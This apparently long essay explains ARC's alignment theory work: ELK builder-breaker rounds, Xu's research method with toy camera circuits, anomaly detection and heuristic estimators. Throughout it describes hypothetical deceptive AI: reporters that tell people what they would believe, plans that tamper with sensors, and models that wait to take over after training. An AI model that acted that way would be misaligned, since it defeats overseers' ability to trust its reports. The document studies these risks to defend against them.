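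The builder could overcome the breaker's objection by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. But Christiano and colleagues point out that this would be hard against a breaker who says no whenever the builder asks whether people could discover some feature of the world by a given method. The AlphaFold comparison makes the breaker's assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and ARC's rules require the builder to refute it.

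The fourth proposal, imitative generalization, searches for a reference manual and breaks much as it did in Christiano's essay. The best manual may have no entry for diamonds or robbers, so its readers could label only the video. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that better data won't be enough on its own, and the builder starts looking at how the reporter arrives at its answers.

### Penalising complexity

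The builder can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = errors + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters make no errors on the training data, so training should favour whichever has the lower penalty, however small λ is. The builder no longer needs a training case on which they disagree.

The fifth proposal is to penalise complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The builder can also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. That shortens the dictionary to a few entries, but the human simulator still needs most of its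 world picture and reasoning procedure.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size because it uses only the video, but the direct translator's dictionary has no obvious size limit. One predictor might represent the world as solid objects, and successively larger ones might use molecules, atoms, and physical fields. In an invented example, the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, and each of these four levels adds 300 units to the direct translator's complexity. At the third level, the direct translator's complexity is 900, so training selects it. At the fourth, it is 1,200, so the penalty favors the human simulator, which it was meant to eliminate.

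The authors admit that this example isn't very realistic and that it can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They give more weight to the messiness of existing networks, where finding the human concepts may already require a complicated dictionary. That seems to be the better argument, but it shows only that translation might be complicated, not that it is more complicated than imitating a person.

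The sixth proposal, a penalty on computing time, looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse the hard reasoning the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to work out what happened from the video. The breaker can again enlarge the predictor, say to 10¹³ variables, so that even looking things up takes a lot of computing time. But the human simulator may then need more time too, because working backward from a video can be extremely hard. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require such hard reasoning. A question that required decoding an encrypted message would be hard enough, but both reporters might fail to answer it. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out that somebody would find training questions for which answering honestly takes the least computing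 time.

### Penalising late information

The seventh proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The video comes last, since the predictor has nothing left to compute once it has one. A reporter that needs the finished video is therefore suspect. The builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. The builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

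Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also predicted whether the screen rips, because that determines what people will believe. The human simulator is penalized for this extra computation, so training favors the direct translator.

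To break this, the breaker needs a case in which the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a careful thief might first rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it's clear that nobody will think he took the diamond, even though it's still unclear whether he will. A bad reporter can save computation by stopping at the first proof that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. Here it stops once the camera is rigged and answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator has to keep going until it establishes whether the diamond is safe, so it uses more computation.

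Training will favour this shortcut if it saves some computation anywhere in the training data. The bad reporter also no longer closely resembles the original human simulator. It may compute the true answer most of the time and switch to what people would believe when that takes less computation, so it would appear honest to a developer who tested it on ordinary cases.

The builder also proposes penalising a reporter that would work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator by slipping in a recording of Klingon, because a translator who fluently translates the Klingon is making it up. The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises what its own predictor looks like and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. The builder then proposes penalising answers that are inconsistent across different cases. The breaker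 suggests that a reporter could learn to look consistent, though "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument far from watertight.

### What each role practises

The builder practises stating a method precisely, including who writes the labels, on which cases, and what training minimises. Shortly after the report, ARC invited the public to submit proposals. Its instructions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, asked for enough precision that a reader could implement the method without having to guess what the proposer meant. A proposer could submit a vague idea if they included one specific version of it. ARC also advised anyone proposing a penalty to work out at least one concrete case in which the penalty favours the direct translator, with all the known difficulties present.

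The breaker practises specifying every relevant detail of a case, including how the predictor works, how people answer questions, what the bad reporter does, and why training would give it at least as good a score as a good reporter would get. ARC recommends a very general way to find such a bad reporter, which is to assume that developers get exactly what they train for. If they minimise some quantity L, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers to make L small, and then asks whether those answers are true.

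One appendix gives a much more detailed example than the diamond, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell shape that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its complexity is expected to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity selects the human simulator. The appendix includes pseudocode for both reporters, but it assumes the growth rates without proving them.

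Both roles also need to recognise when a new proposal falls to an old counterexample. The Alignment Research Center listed the features of its test cases so far and required a new proposal either to work in a world that has all of them at once or to show that such a world is impossible. These are some of them:

| Feature of the test case | Proposal that fails because of it |
|---|---|
| People can't learn everything the predictor represents within the budget | Labels from people with AI assistants |
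| Translating is more complex than imitating a person | Penalty on complexity |
| Translating takes more computing than imitating a person | Penalty on computing time |
| People's future beliefs are sometimes clear before the truth is | Penalty on late information |
| The predictor is huge but has a short description, so it's easy to memorise | Penalty on working with many predictors |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains good exercises in this. Some people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two worlds produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answers in both, and the direct translator doesn't. But a bad reporter can vary its answers without making them true, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. This reporter is still simpler and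 faster than the direct translator wherever imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. So this seemingly new proposal fails because of a feature already on the list.

Other cases are less clear. Several people proposed penalising the reporter for the number of the predictor's variables it reads, while letting it choose which ones. The careful thief suggests how this could fail, since a few variables may be enough to determine what people will believe when the truth depends on many more. ARC judged that this counterexample was not technically the old one but had an identical structure, and was unsure whether to count it as new.

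A proposal to penalise sudden changes in the answers did need a new kind of counterexample, the first to depend on how the predictor stores information. In a series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing about the theft has changed. To break the proposal, ARC imagined a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers can jump as well.

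### What the written exchange leaves out

Christiano and colleagues chose these rounds afterwards because the proposals were simple and would illustrate the method. An appendix contains the ideas that excited them most at the time, which they describe as more complex, less concrete and without clear counterexamples. Their favourite was to look at the *reasons* why a reporter's answers fit together, and they admitted that it was still pretty vague. A learner who works through the main text therefore practises on proposals whose flaws had already been found, and sees little of how the researchers handled an idea they couldn't yet break or state precisely.

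The published order is also tidier than the order of the research. Christiano began with the more ominous possibility that training produces an AI that competently pursues its own goals, not with easy questions about a vault. He tried to deal with that possibility using imitative generalization, and only then arrived at the mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's. An earlier draft also covered several other kinds of predictor, including one that reasons by logical deduction. The authors cut these because, as far as they could tell, none changed the overall analysis.

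The published rounds are also shorter than real ones. In practice, the builder often gets to revise the description of the good reporter, using ideas from the bad one, before the round ends. In the published rounds, the good reporter is always the direct translator.

The work appears to have been slow. In an April 2022 summary quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Xu wrote that the group had spent about nine months on the problem. He felt they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't hit a core obstruction, and he put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The report doesn't record how long each idea looked sound before somebody broke it, or how many attempted counterexamples turned out to be wrong. For a learner, a better example of a counterexample failing is the story about atoms in Christiano's essay, which he first rejected and then repaired.

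## Reducing a problem to cases small enough to compute

Nobody can calculate what would happen in the vault scenario from ARC's report, which involves thieves and a predictor with 10¹³ variables, so the builder and breaker have to argue about it. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, explains in his essay *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* how to reduce such scenarios to problems small enough to work out on a sheet of paper. The essay grew mostly out of conversations with Christiano and appears to be the closest thing to a training text that anyone at ARC has published.

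Xu thinks theorists work in much the same way as experimenters, and that people wrongly imagine them sitting in a room until a brilliant idea arrives. Both look at data, develop a feel for what is going on, state a hypothesis and try to refute it. The theorist's data are thought experiments, simple artificial examples and computations. Xu quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how mathematicians solve a major problem. They solve a small case, extend the method to a few more cases, and notice that it relies on some property those cases share. Then they find cases without the property, take the simplest one and start again, perhaps with a method from another field. This can go on for years.

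Xu states ARC's problem as designing an algorithm that accomplishes a task T in every situation S. For example, T might be getting honest answers from an AI, and S might be any way the AI could work internally. The theorist first learns to judge, case by case, what should happen. Once those judgments are precise and consistent enough, the theorist can write down the rule behind them, and that rule is the algorithm. Xu divides the work into four modes:

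1. Decide what should happen in real-world cases.
2. Work out what that implies for simple cases.
3. State a general algorithm that does the right thing in the simple cases.
4. Find a case in which the algorithm does the wrong thing.

In practice, researchers work on all four steps at once, with more emphasis on one or another. Xu says it's common to spend a day or two on one step, but he would begin to worry after about three, because the feedback comes from moving between steps. For instance, someone who spends two weeks deciding what they want won't learn whether any algorithm could provide it.

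### Real cases and potshots

In the first mode, Xu takes one situation after another and asks what accomplishing the task would look like there. He tries to be more specific, ideally by writing pseudocode, because vague thinking can hide structure that the algorithm will need. If an outcome seems bad, he tries to tell a story in which it leads to real harm, such as sensor tampering that ends in murder. He also asks what assumptions would make an outcome good, and looks for situations that contain only part of the difficulty so he can deal with that part separately. He also considers what he would want if something weird were going on, such as an AI subtly manipulating the people it answers to.

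ARC's researchers began with an AI that models the world as a physics simulation and another that reasons in logical sentences. According to Xu, the Game of Life example was a small breakthrough because it let them say extremely precisely what they wanted in at least one case. He suggests trying others, such as using the chess program Stockfish itself as the predictor. Researchers need definite answers in only a handful of cases, which they later use to judge whether an algorithm has succeeded.

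People can already propose algorithms at this stage. Xu calls these potshots, meaning quick attempts at the real problem without much understanding of it. They are worth trying because the problem may turn out to be easy, just as people can often solve simple maths problems by manipulating symbols without understanding what the proof means. A failed potshot also helps to show what makes the problem hard, so Xu thinks it's often worth writing out both the algorithm and its counterexample in full, even if nobody expects the details to make the algorithm work. He describes most of the proposals in the report on eliciting latent knowledge as potshots. The group thought there was a non-trivial chance that one of them would work, but none did.

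Potshots are of limited use because real cases are so complicated. A researcher can easily propose training a model to imitate what a human would say and hoping that it generalises, but it's very hard to tell what that would produce. The researcher can still reject the proposal with a failure story, but Xu concedes that deciding whether the story is plausible takes a lot of judgement, as Shah had found. The second mode uses simple cases, which are meant to require much less judgement.

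### Two cameras and a diamond

In the second mode, Xu asks whether he can specify literally every detail of a case. One way is to write it as a Boolean circuit, in which every variable is either true or false and AND, OR and NOT combine them. He was considering the following circuit when he wrote the essay. Let d mean that the diamond is in the vault, and let hx and hy mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y. Then

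x = d OR hx

y = d OR hy,

so each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera. The problem is to find a formula for the direct translator, the honest reporter. Xu says that d would clearly be good and "x AND y" would be bad. He then asks whether "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" is also acceptable, and leaves the question open.

An obvious way to compare the two formulas is by how often each agrees with d. Xu gives no probabilities. For illustration, suppose the diamond is there 90% of the time, hackers control each camera 1% of the time, and all three events are independent.

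| Diamond | Hacked cameras | Chance | x AND y | d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | None | 88.209% | Yes | Yes |
| There | One | 1.782% | Yes | No |
| There | Both | 0.009% | Yes | No |
| Gone | None | 9.801% | No | No |
| Gone | One | 0.198% | No | No |
| Gone | Both | 0.001% | Yes | No |

"x AND y" is wrong only when the diamond is gone and both cameras are hacked:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

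or 1 case in 100,000. The other formula is wrong whenever the diamond is there and at least one camera is hacked:

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8% of cases. It is wrong roughly 1,800 times as often, yet it's the one Xu is willing to consider. So he can't be judging the formulas by how often they agree with the truth.

Xu doesn't explain his verdict, but the vault story suggests a reason. "x AND y" uses only what the cameras show, so it is a small human simulator, and its only mistake is reporting a stolen diamond as safe. The 1 in 100,000 figure also applies only to situations that arise by chance, whereas the AI in the vault chooses its plans. If it searches for plans that make the reporter answer yes, and hacking two cameras is easier than guarding a diamond, that mistake may become the usual result.

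The other formula's only errors are false alarms. An owner might be happy to reject every plan that involves hacking, but "no" is still the wrong answer if the diamond is there. With a hundred cameras, each hacked 1% of the time, the same kind of formula would wrongly output "no" about 63% of the time when the diamond is there. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the owner wants the reporter for, which is a question for the first mode.

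Xu then makes the case harder. Something might obstruct a camera, which he writes as ox or oy:

x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx

y = (d AND NOT oy) OR hy.

Now the diamond can be in the vault while neither camera shows it, and he asks what the direct translator is. He also asks what to do if d, hx and hy are not independent because they are all outputs of a complicated circuit. In a real vault, for example, the people who take the diamond may well be the people who hack the cameras.

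### Checking that the answers are consistent

Researchers can also check whether their intuitions about different toy cases agree. Xu looks for two toy models of one real situation and asks whether he wants the same thing in both. For example, "a AND b" is equivalent to "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" by one of De Morgan's laws, so anyone who wants different answers for these two circuits has made a mistake somewhere.

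He also looks for local rules, which determine what he wants from a combination once he knows what he wants from its parts. If f(a) is what he wants in case a, he might conjecture that

f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b).

In the camera example, suppose we want both f(x) and f(y) to equal d. The rule then gives f(x AND y) = d AND d = d, as it should. Rules for OR and NOT should agree with it when someone rewrites the circuit using De Morgan's laws. If no set of rules can satisfy all these demands at once, the researcher has an impossibility result.

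The same check can break an algorithm. As an invented example, suppose someone proposes to answer with whichever variable appears in the formulas for both cameras. For Xu's first circuit that gives d, the right answer. But one can also write camera x as

x = (d OR hx) AND (d OR hx OR hy).

This formula is true in exactly the same cases as before, because the second bracket is true whenever the first one is. But now hy, like d, appears in both cameras' formulas, so the algorithm can't choose between them. Nothing in the vault has changed, so the algorithm's result must depend on how somebody wrote the circuit.

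### From cases to an algorithm and back

In the third mode, the researcher looks for the reasoning behind the answers. Xu asks how he knew what he wanted in one case and whether he would want the same in a very similar one. If two cases get different answers, he asks what distinguishes them and tries to describe a sequence of cases that leads from one to the other. He also asks whether a toy case could stand for two real situations that need different answers, and whether all his cases share some property the algorithm relies on. He has seen this last problem in machine learning, where a complicated method may do well only because a simple baseline such as linear regression would too. Similarly, a complicated algorithm can get every toy case right by picking the simplest answer.

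In the invented example, the reason for choosing d was presumably that the diamond can affect both cameras and each hack can affect only one. The builder can therefore repair the algorithm to answer with the variable that can *change* both cameras. Changing hy cannot change what camera x shows, however anyone writes the formula, so the algorithm gives d again.

Researchers trying to state a general rule often find that they were treating one case differently without noticing. Xu suggests splitting the problem in two, showing that the two treatments are really the same, or going back to the examples until the intuition is sharper. He argues that if you can intuitively solve every case, your intuition must be reliably executing some algorithm, which you only need to extract. That seems too optimistic. Researchers check only a handful of cases, and having an ability is different from being able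 to write it down. For decades, programmers failed to write rules for recognising faces, which people do effortlessly.

Xu generally finds the fourth mode much easier than the others, because by then the researcher has a precise algorithm and a precise statement of what it should do. He asks whether he can describe the failing case more specifically and state what he wants even more precisely. He also asks whether the algorithm fails in a similar real-world case, which he could then simplify. He distrusts the feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" and keeps working on it until he can say exactly why.

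Xu's example is sorting a list of n numbers with fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons. He says you can probably find out whether an algorithm does this by trying it on the list 4, 2, 1, 3. But that list is too short to rule out the most familiar kind of slow algorithm, which compares every pair. Comparing every pair of four numbers takes only 6 comparisons, and the limit is 16. The algorithm first exceeds the limit at 18 numbers, when it makes 153 comparisons and the limit is about 150. The example still supports Xu's point, because anyone can find that case with a little arithmetic, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether an algorithm was "fast enough" if that were the only goal.

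Xu gives no detailed examples of the third and fourth modes from ARC's own work, because they would need too much context. The builder and breaker do most of their work in these modes, so a newcomer has to learn much of that work somewhere else.

### One hack for both cameras

Xu's next variation breaks the repaired algorithm. He supposes that the two hacks are strongly correlated and then takes this to the limit, where a single hack h controls both cameras:

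x = d OR h

y = d OR h.

With the same illustrative probabilities, "x AND y" is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases, a hundred times as often as before. A deeper problem is that d and h can each change both cameras. Swapping the two letters leaves the circuit the same, so no algorithm that looks only at the circuit can tell which one is the diamond.

When a toy case turns out to be impossible, Xu generally goes back to the real case and asks whether it still looks solvable and what structure the simplified model is missing. He compares this to NP-hard problems. Nobody has an efficient method that always works for them, but computers still solve many instances quickly because those instances have extra structure.

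The circuit does not show how often each event happens. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, in which Christiano describes joint work with Xu, uses these frequencies to distinguish a diamond from a hack. Developers prepare training data in which tampering is very rare, and choose a number ε larger than the fraction of cases with a diamond on camera that involve tampering. They consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases. On a new input, they trust the cameras only if *every* such set explains why a diamond appears.

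With the illustrative probabilities, the cameras show a diamond in 90.1% of cases. In 90% the diamond is there, and in 0.1% there is only a hack. If ε is 1%, a set of reasons has to cover at least 99% of the 90.1%, which is about 89.2%. "The diamond is there" qualifies by itself, but "somebody hacked the cameras" doesn't. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the cameras, the set containing only "the diamond is there" doesn't explain the picture, so the method raises an alarm. If the diamond is still there, every qualifying set explains the picture and there is no alarm. The method works only if the training data is clean, because if the cameras were hacked in most of the training cases, it would mistake the hack for the diamond.

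It can also raise an alarm about harmless new behaviour. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training and the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond appears for an unusual reason, as it would after tampering. Christiano suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, to pinpoint what they have in common. Both respond to the diamond still being there, whether nobody came or the AI stopped a thief, while tampering affects the sensors without acting through the diamond. The idea looked plausible to the Alignment Research Center for simple kinds of explanation, but the group mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

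Xu acknowledged the same problem in an interview with Filan (2023). Suppose an AI checks the date every day and plans to kill everyone on day 50, but training stops at day 40. Xu hopes to catch it because the check always gave the same result in training and gives a different one on day 50. But a method that flags every change like this might also flag an AI for seeing the year 2024 for the first time. Filan pointed out that a person learning chess has new thoughts but reasons in the same general way as before. If that counts as doing the same thing, then an AI that always waits until it can take over might also be doing the same thing when it finally takes over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

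It isn't clear that we can always tell apart two causes of the same output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes for every a because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Someone who knew only this test could search for a prime with some special property and end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI searching for plans that look good on camera could end up with one that tampers with the camera.

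Mathematicians have since found tests that separate the two kinds of number, so this isn't a full counterexample. Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that all known efficient methods fail to distinguish. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. An exotic counterexample might interest only theorists, but he considers one extremely valuable to ARC because of ARC's worst-case standard.

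### Networks small enough to work through by hand

ARC's researchers also do this with trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest one that the researchers analyse in detail has 10 weights and handles lists of two, so it only has to find the smaller number. They used what they learned from it to build a version by hand that is always right. It has two neurons and reads the numbers a and b one at a time:

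after a: max(0, a) and max(0, −a)

after b: max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b).

The score for "first" is the first neuron minus the second, which equals b − a. The score for "second" is the reverse, a − b. For the list 3, 5 the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first number.

The trained network makes an error about once in 13,000 lists, because its weights don't balance exactly and it can confuse two nearly equal numbers. The researchers calculated a rate from the weights that was very close to the measured one, but they did so by checking each region where the network follows a single simple formula. The number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this method isn't the kind of general algorithm that Xu's third mode requires.

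Of the networks in the collection, the largest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it more or less understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights and worked out roughly what several of its 16 neurons do, but couldn't turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC also aims to identify the structure that training puts into a network and use it to improve such estimates. Winer writes in his overview for ARC that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be a huge red flag.

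### Exploring without a goal

The most important tip at the end of Xu's essay is to be as specific and concrete as possible, which doesn't necessarily mean using everyday examples. He thinks "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" is a worse example than 1,000-bit strings from a fully specified random process, where a string counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are 1. He also recommends having the courage to do tedious calculations, like John von Neumann, who cheerfully carried on when the search for a counterexample led to a horrible infinite series. When there are several possible next steps, Xu thinks it's usually better to try a little of each than to pursue one at length.

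Xu also advises people to ask what they hope to learn before they start a calculation, because "unguided exploration is seldom that useful". Over days and weeks, they should be able to point to concrete examples or algorithms as progress, not just a sense that they understand more.

aysja, a LessWrong user, objected that advice like this would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years travelling as a naturalist, basically for fun, and the small differences he noticed between animals led him towards natural selection. Michael Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting, and they prepared the way for James Clerk Maxwell's theory. Darwin also spent about a year and a half trying to work out why species change. A few months in, he saw that breeders cause change by selecting animals, but he took about another year to see how nature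 could do the selecting. By Xu's standard, he might have seemed stuck for much of that time.

In another discussion, aysja argued that feedback works well in engineering, where people know what they are aiming for, but that alignment is still an early-stage science, where the difficulty is finding the right question. Researchers in such a science may have to stay confused for years, and pressure to show progress tends to make them formalise too soon, using the closest existing concept.

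Xu says at the start of his essay that he is describing one way to do one type of research, and that other ways and types are productive too. This is a good answer to the objection that Darwin worked differently, but aysja had seen the disclaimer and worried that people would forget it after pages of general-sounding tips. The disclaimer also doesn't settle whether the advice suits ARC's own problems. Quick feedback makes sense for the camera circuits because they have a definite target. "Explanation" was a much less settled concept when the group began building a method on it, and the group could have formalised the wrong thing.

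But Darwin and Faraday are somewhat misleading examples, because they were exploring nature, which could surprise them whether or not they had a plan. A theorist who explores only by thinking is less likely to run into an unexpected fact, and probably benefits more from a goal. Darwin and Faraday are also famous because their exploring paid off, and few people remember the naturalists who found nothing useful. Xu's limits are also looser than they may sound, because the three days apply to one step in isolation, and a researcher can spend months on a problem while still producing a new example every week. Another commenter asked whether "days or weeks" was the right scale for computational complexity or other alignment research, and Xu's essay gives no evidence either way.

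The objection seems strongest when applied to choosing a problem. Xu's questions help someone who already has a task T find an algorithm for it, but they don't help much in deciding which T is worth the effort.

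## Breaking algorithms with mathematics since 2022

In 2022 ARC's theory group began looking for methods to estimate a number, such as how often a network gives a particular output, by analysing the calculation that produces it. A breaker can refute a method by working out the right number and showing that the estimate is far off, so nobody has to judge whether a story is plausible.

### The presumption of independence

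Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) published the new task in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, where they tried to turn a habit of mathematicians into an algorithm. When mathematicians can't calculate how often two things happen together, they often multiply the separate frequencies, as in the argument about conditions A, B and C, and revise the result if somebody finds a connection. For example, about 1 in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, so multiplying gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² values of x for which x and x + 2 are both prime. The same method gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of those two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For x and x + 2, all the known connections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

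Christiano and colleagues call the algorithm they want a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, which new arguments can change. They list six properties a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates for its terms, and the estimate for a quantity shouldn't be negative if one of the arguments proves that the quantity can't be.

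These properties give a breaker something exact to check. Suppose an estimator collects every proven upper and lower bound on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1. But the estimator returns ½ for each, so its estimates add up to 2.

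### Three rounds with bits

The following exchange is an invented example. The builder wants to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The builder starts by tracking only averages, so the estimate for X AND Y is the average of X times the average of Y. The breaker offers the circuit a AND a. The estimator returns ½ × ½ = ¼, but a AND a equals a, so its true average is ½.

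The builder adds covariances to the estimate. The covariance of X and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of a with itself is ½ − ¼ = ¼, and adding this to the old estimate gives the correct ½. The breaker now picks a AND b AND c, where c = a XOR b. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the four equally likely values of (a, b, c) are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these bits are independent, so every covariance between them is 0 and the estimator returns ⅛. The correct value is 0, because the three bits are never all 1.

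The builder then tracks three-way dependence, the part of the average of abc that the averages and covariances don't account for. Here that is 0 − ⅛ = −⅛, and adding it brings the estimate down to 0. The breaker makes c a third independent bit and sets d = a XOR b XOR c. Any three of the four bits are independent, so the estimator detects no dependence and returns 1/16. But whenever a, b and c are all 1, d is 1, so the true average of abcd is ⅛.

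| What the estimator tracks | The breaker's circuit | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | a AND a | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Averages and pairs | a AND b AND c, with c = a XOR b | 1/8 | 0 |
| Averages, pairs and triples | a AND b AND c AND d, with d = a XOR b XOR c | 1/16 | 1/8 |

The breaker needs no new ideas after this. If the estimator tracks dependence among up to k bits, the breaker takes k independent bits and adds one more, the XOR of them all. Any k of these k + 1 bits are independent, so

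estimate = 1/2ᵏ⁺¹

truth = 1/2ᵏ if k is odd, and 0 if k is even.

The circuit a AND a belongs to the same family, because with k = 1 the extra bit is a copy of a. Every fixed level therefore fails on some case in this family, which is enough to reject all the levels under ARC's worst-case standard. Raising the level also quickly increases the computation required. A circuit with 1,000 bits has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four.

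The builder has to change the design, and one option is to let someone tell the estimator which dependencies matter. In the last round, it only needed to track a, b, c and d together. Christiano and colleagues suggest this approach for circuits, and mention large XORs as one thing someone might point out in an argument.

### Squares with negative averages

An appendix to the 2022 paper describes an estimator of this kind, called cumulant propagation. Cumulants extend averages and covariances to larger groups of variables. The first-order cumulant is the average, the second-order one is the covariance, and the higher ones measure dependence that the lower ones miss, like the −⅛ above. The estimator goes through a calculation step by step, computing each result's cumulants from those of earlier results. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the estimator sets all the others to zero.

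In the XOR cases, ignoring a cumulant led to estimates that were wrong but at least possible. The appendix has cases where the estimate is impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1 (the variance is a variable's covariance with itself). The covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are 0.9, and the argument doesn't list the covariance of X with Z. Writing E for the average,

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

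The estimator sets the missing covariance to 0 and returns −1.2, but a square is never negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z both tend to move with Y. This guess raises the estimate to 0.42.

This repair is fast enough for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of none for higher orders that avoided an exponential slowdown. In their example, X has average 0, variance 1 and a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and the estimator ignores the sixth-order cumulant. They get −8,485 for the average of (100X − X³)². (They take the average of X⁴ to be 100, but it should be 103, which gives −9,085.) The builder could replace every negative result with 0, but that discards what the estimator has computed, and the estimate for a sum may no longer equal the sum of the estimates for its terms.

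A breaker who finds a case like this doesn't need to know the true answer. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) named finding an estimator without this defect as its research priority.

### Random sampling as the standard

An estimator can be perfectly consistent and still too inaccurate to be useful, so in 2025 the group chose a benchmark for its methods. The benchmark was sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output, which involves running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and colleagues, made outperforming it the group's goal. Neyman writes that the group previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough.

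Nobody can run enough tests to measure very rare failures by sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that these failures still matter because they can become common when circumstances change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC wants to replace sampling with mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from a network's weights and structure. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs without extrapolating to the rest. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may return 1 only with that explanation. Winer adds in his overview for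 ARC that an estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as its estimate doesn't rely on the others being similar.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing effort. In the first version, every network architecture M has an estimator G, and for any weights θ there is an explanation π, of length at most proportional to that of the weights, such that

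(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].

G may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, and the right-hand side is the squared error expected from sampling that many inputs.

To make this plausible, ARC gives the example of a circuit that a crude argument suggests will output 1 half the time, when the true figure is 49%. A sampler can detect the gap with about 10,000 inputs. The gap might arise because several gates share an input, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 patterns happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten bits, because the estimator has time to check all 1,024 patterns.

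The same post shows that the first version of the principle breaks, because π could contain the answer. It fixes this by giving the network a second input, c, chosen at random, and requiring G to be accurate on average over c. The short explanation π then has to help with many different questions, and it has no room to list all the answers.

Winer describes a possible counterexample from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what the program outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, an estimator given only the weights would find no usable structure. ARC's answer is to watch training and build the explanation as the structure forms. ARC accepts that this might double the cost of training.

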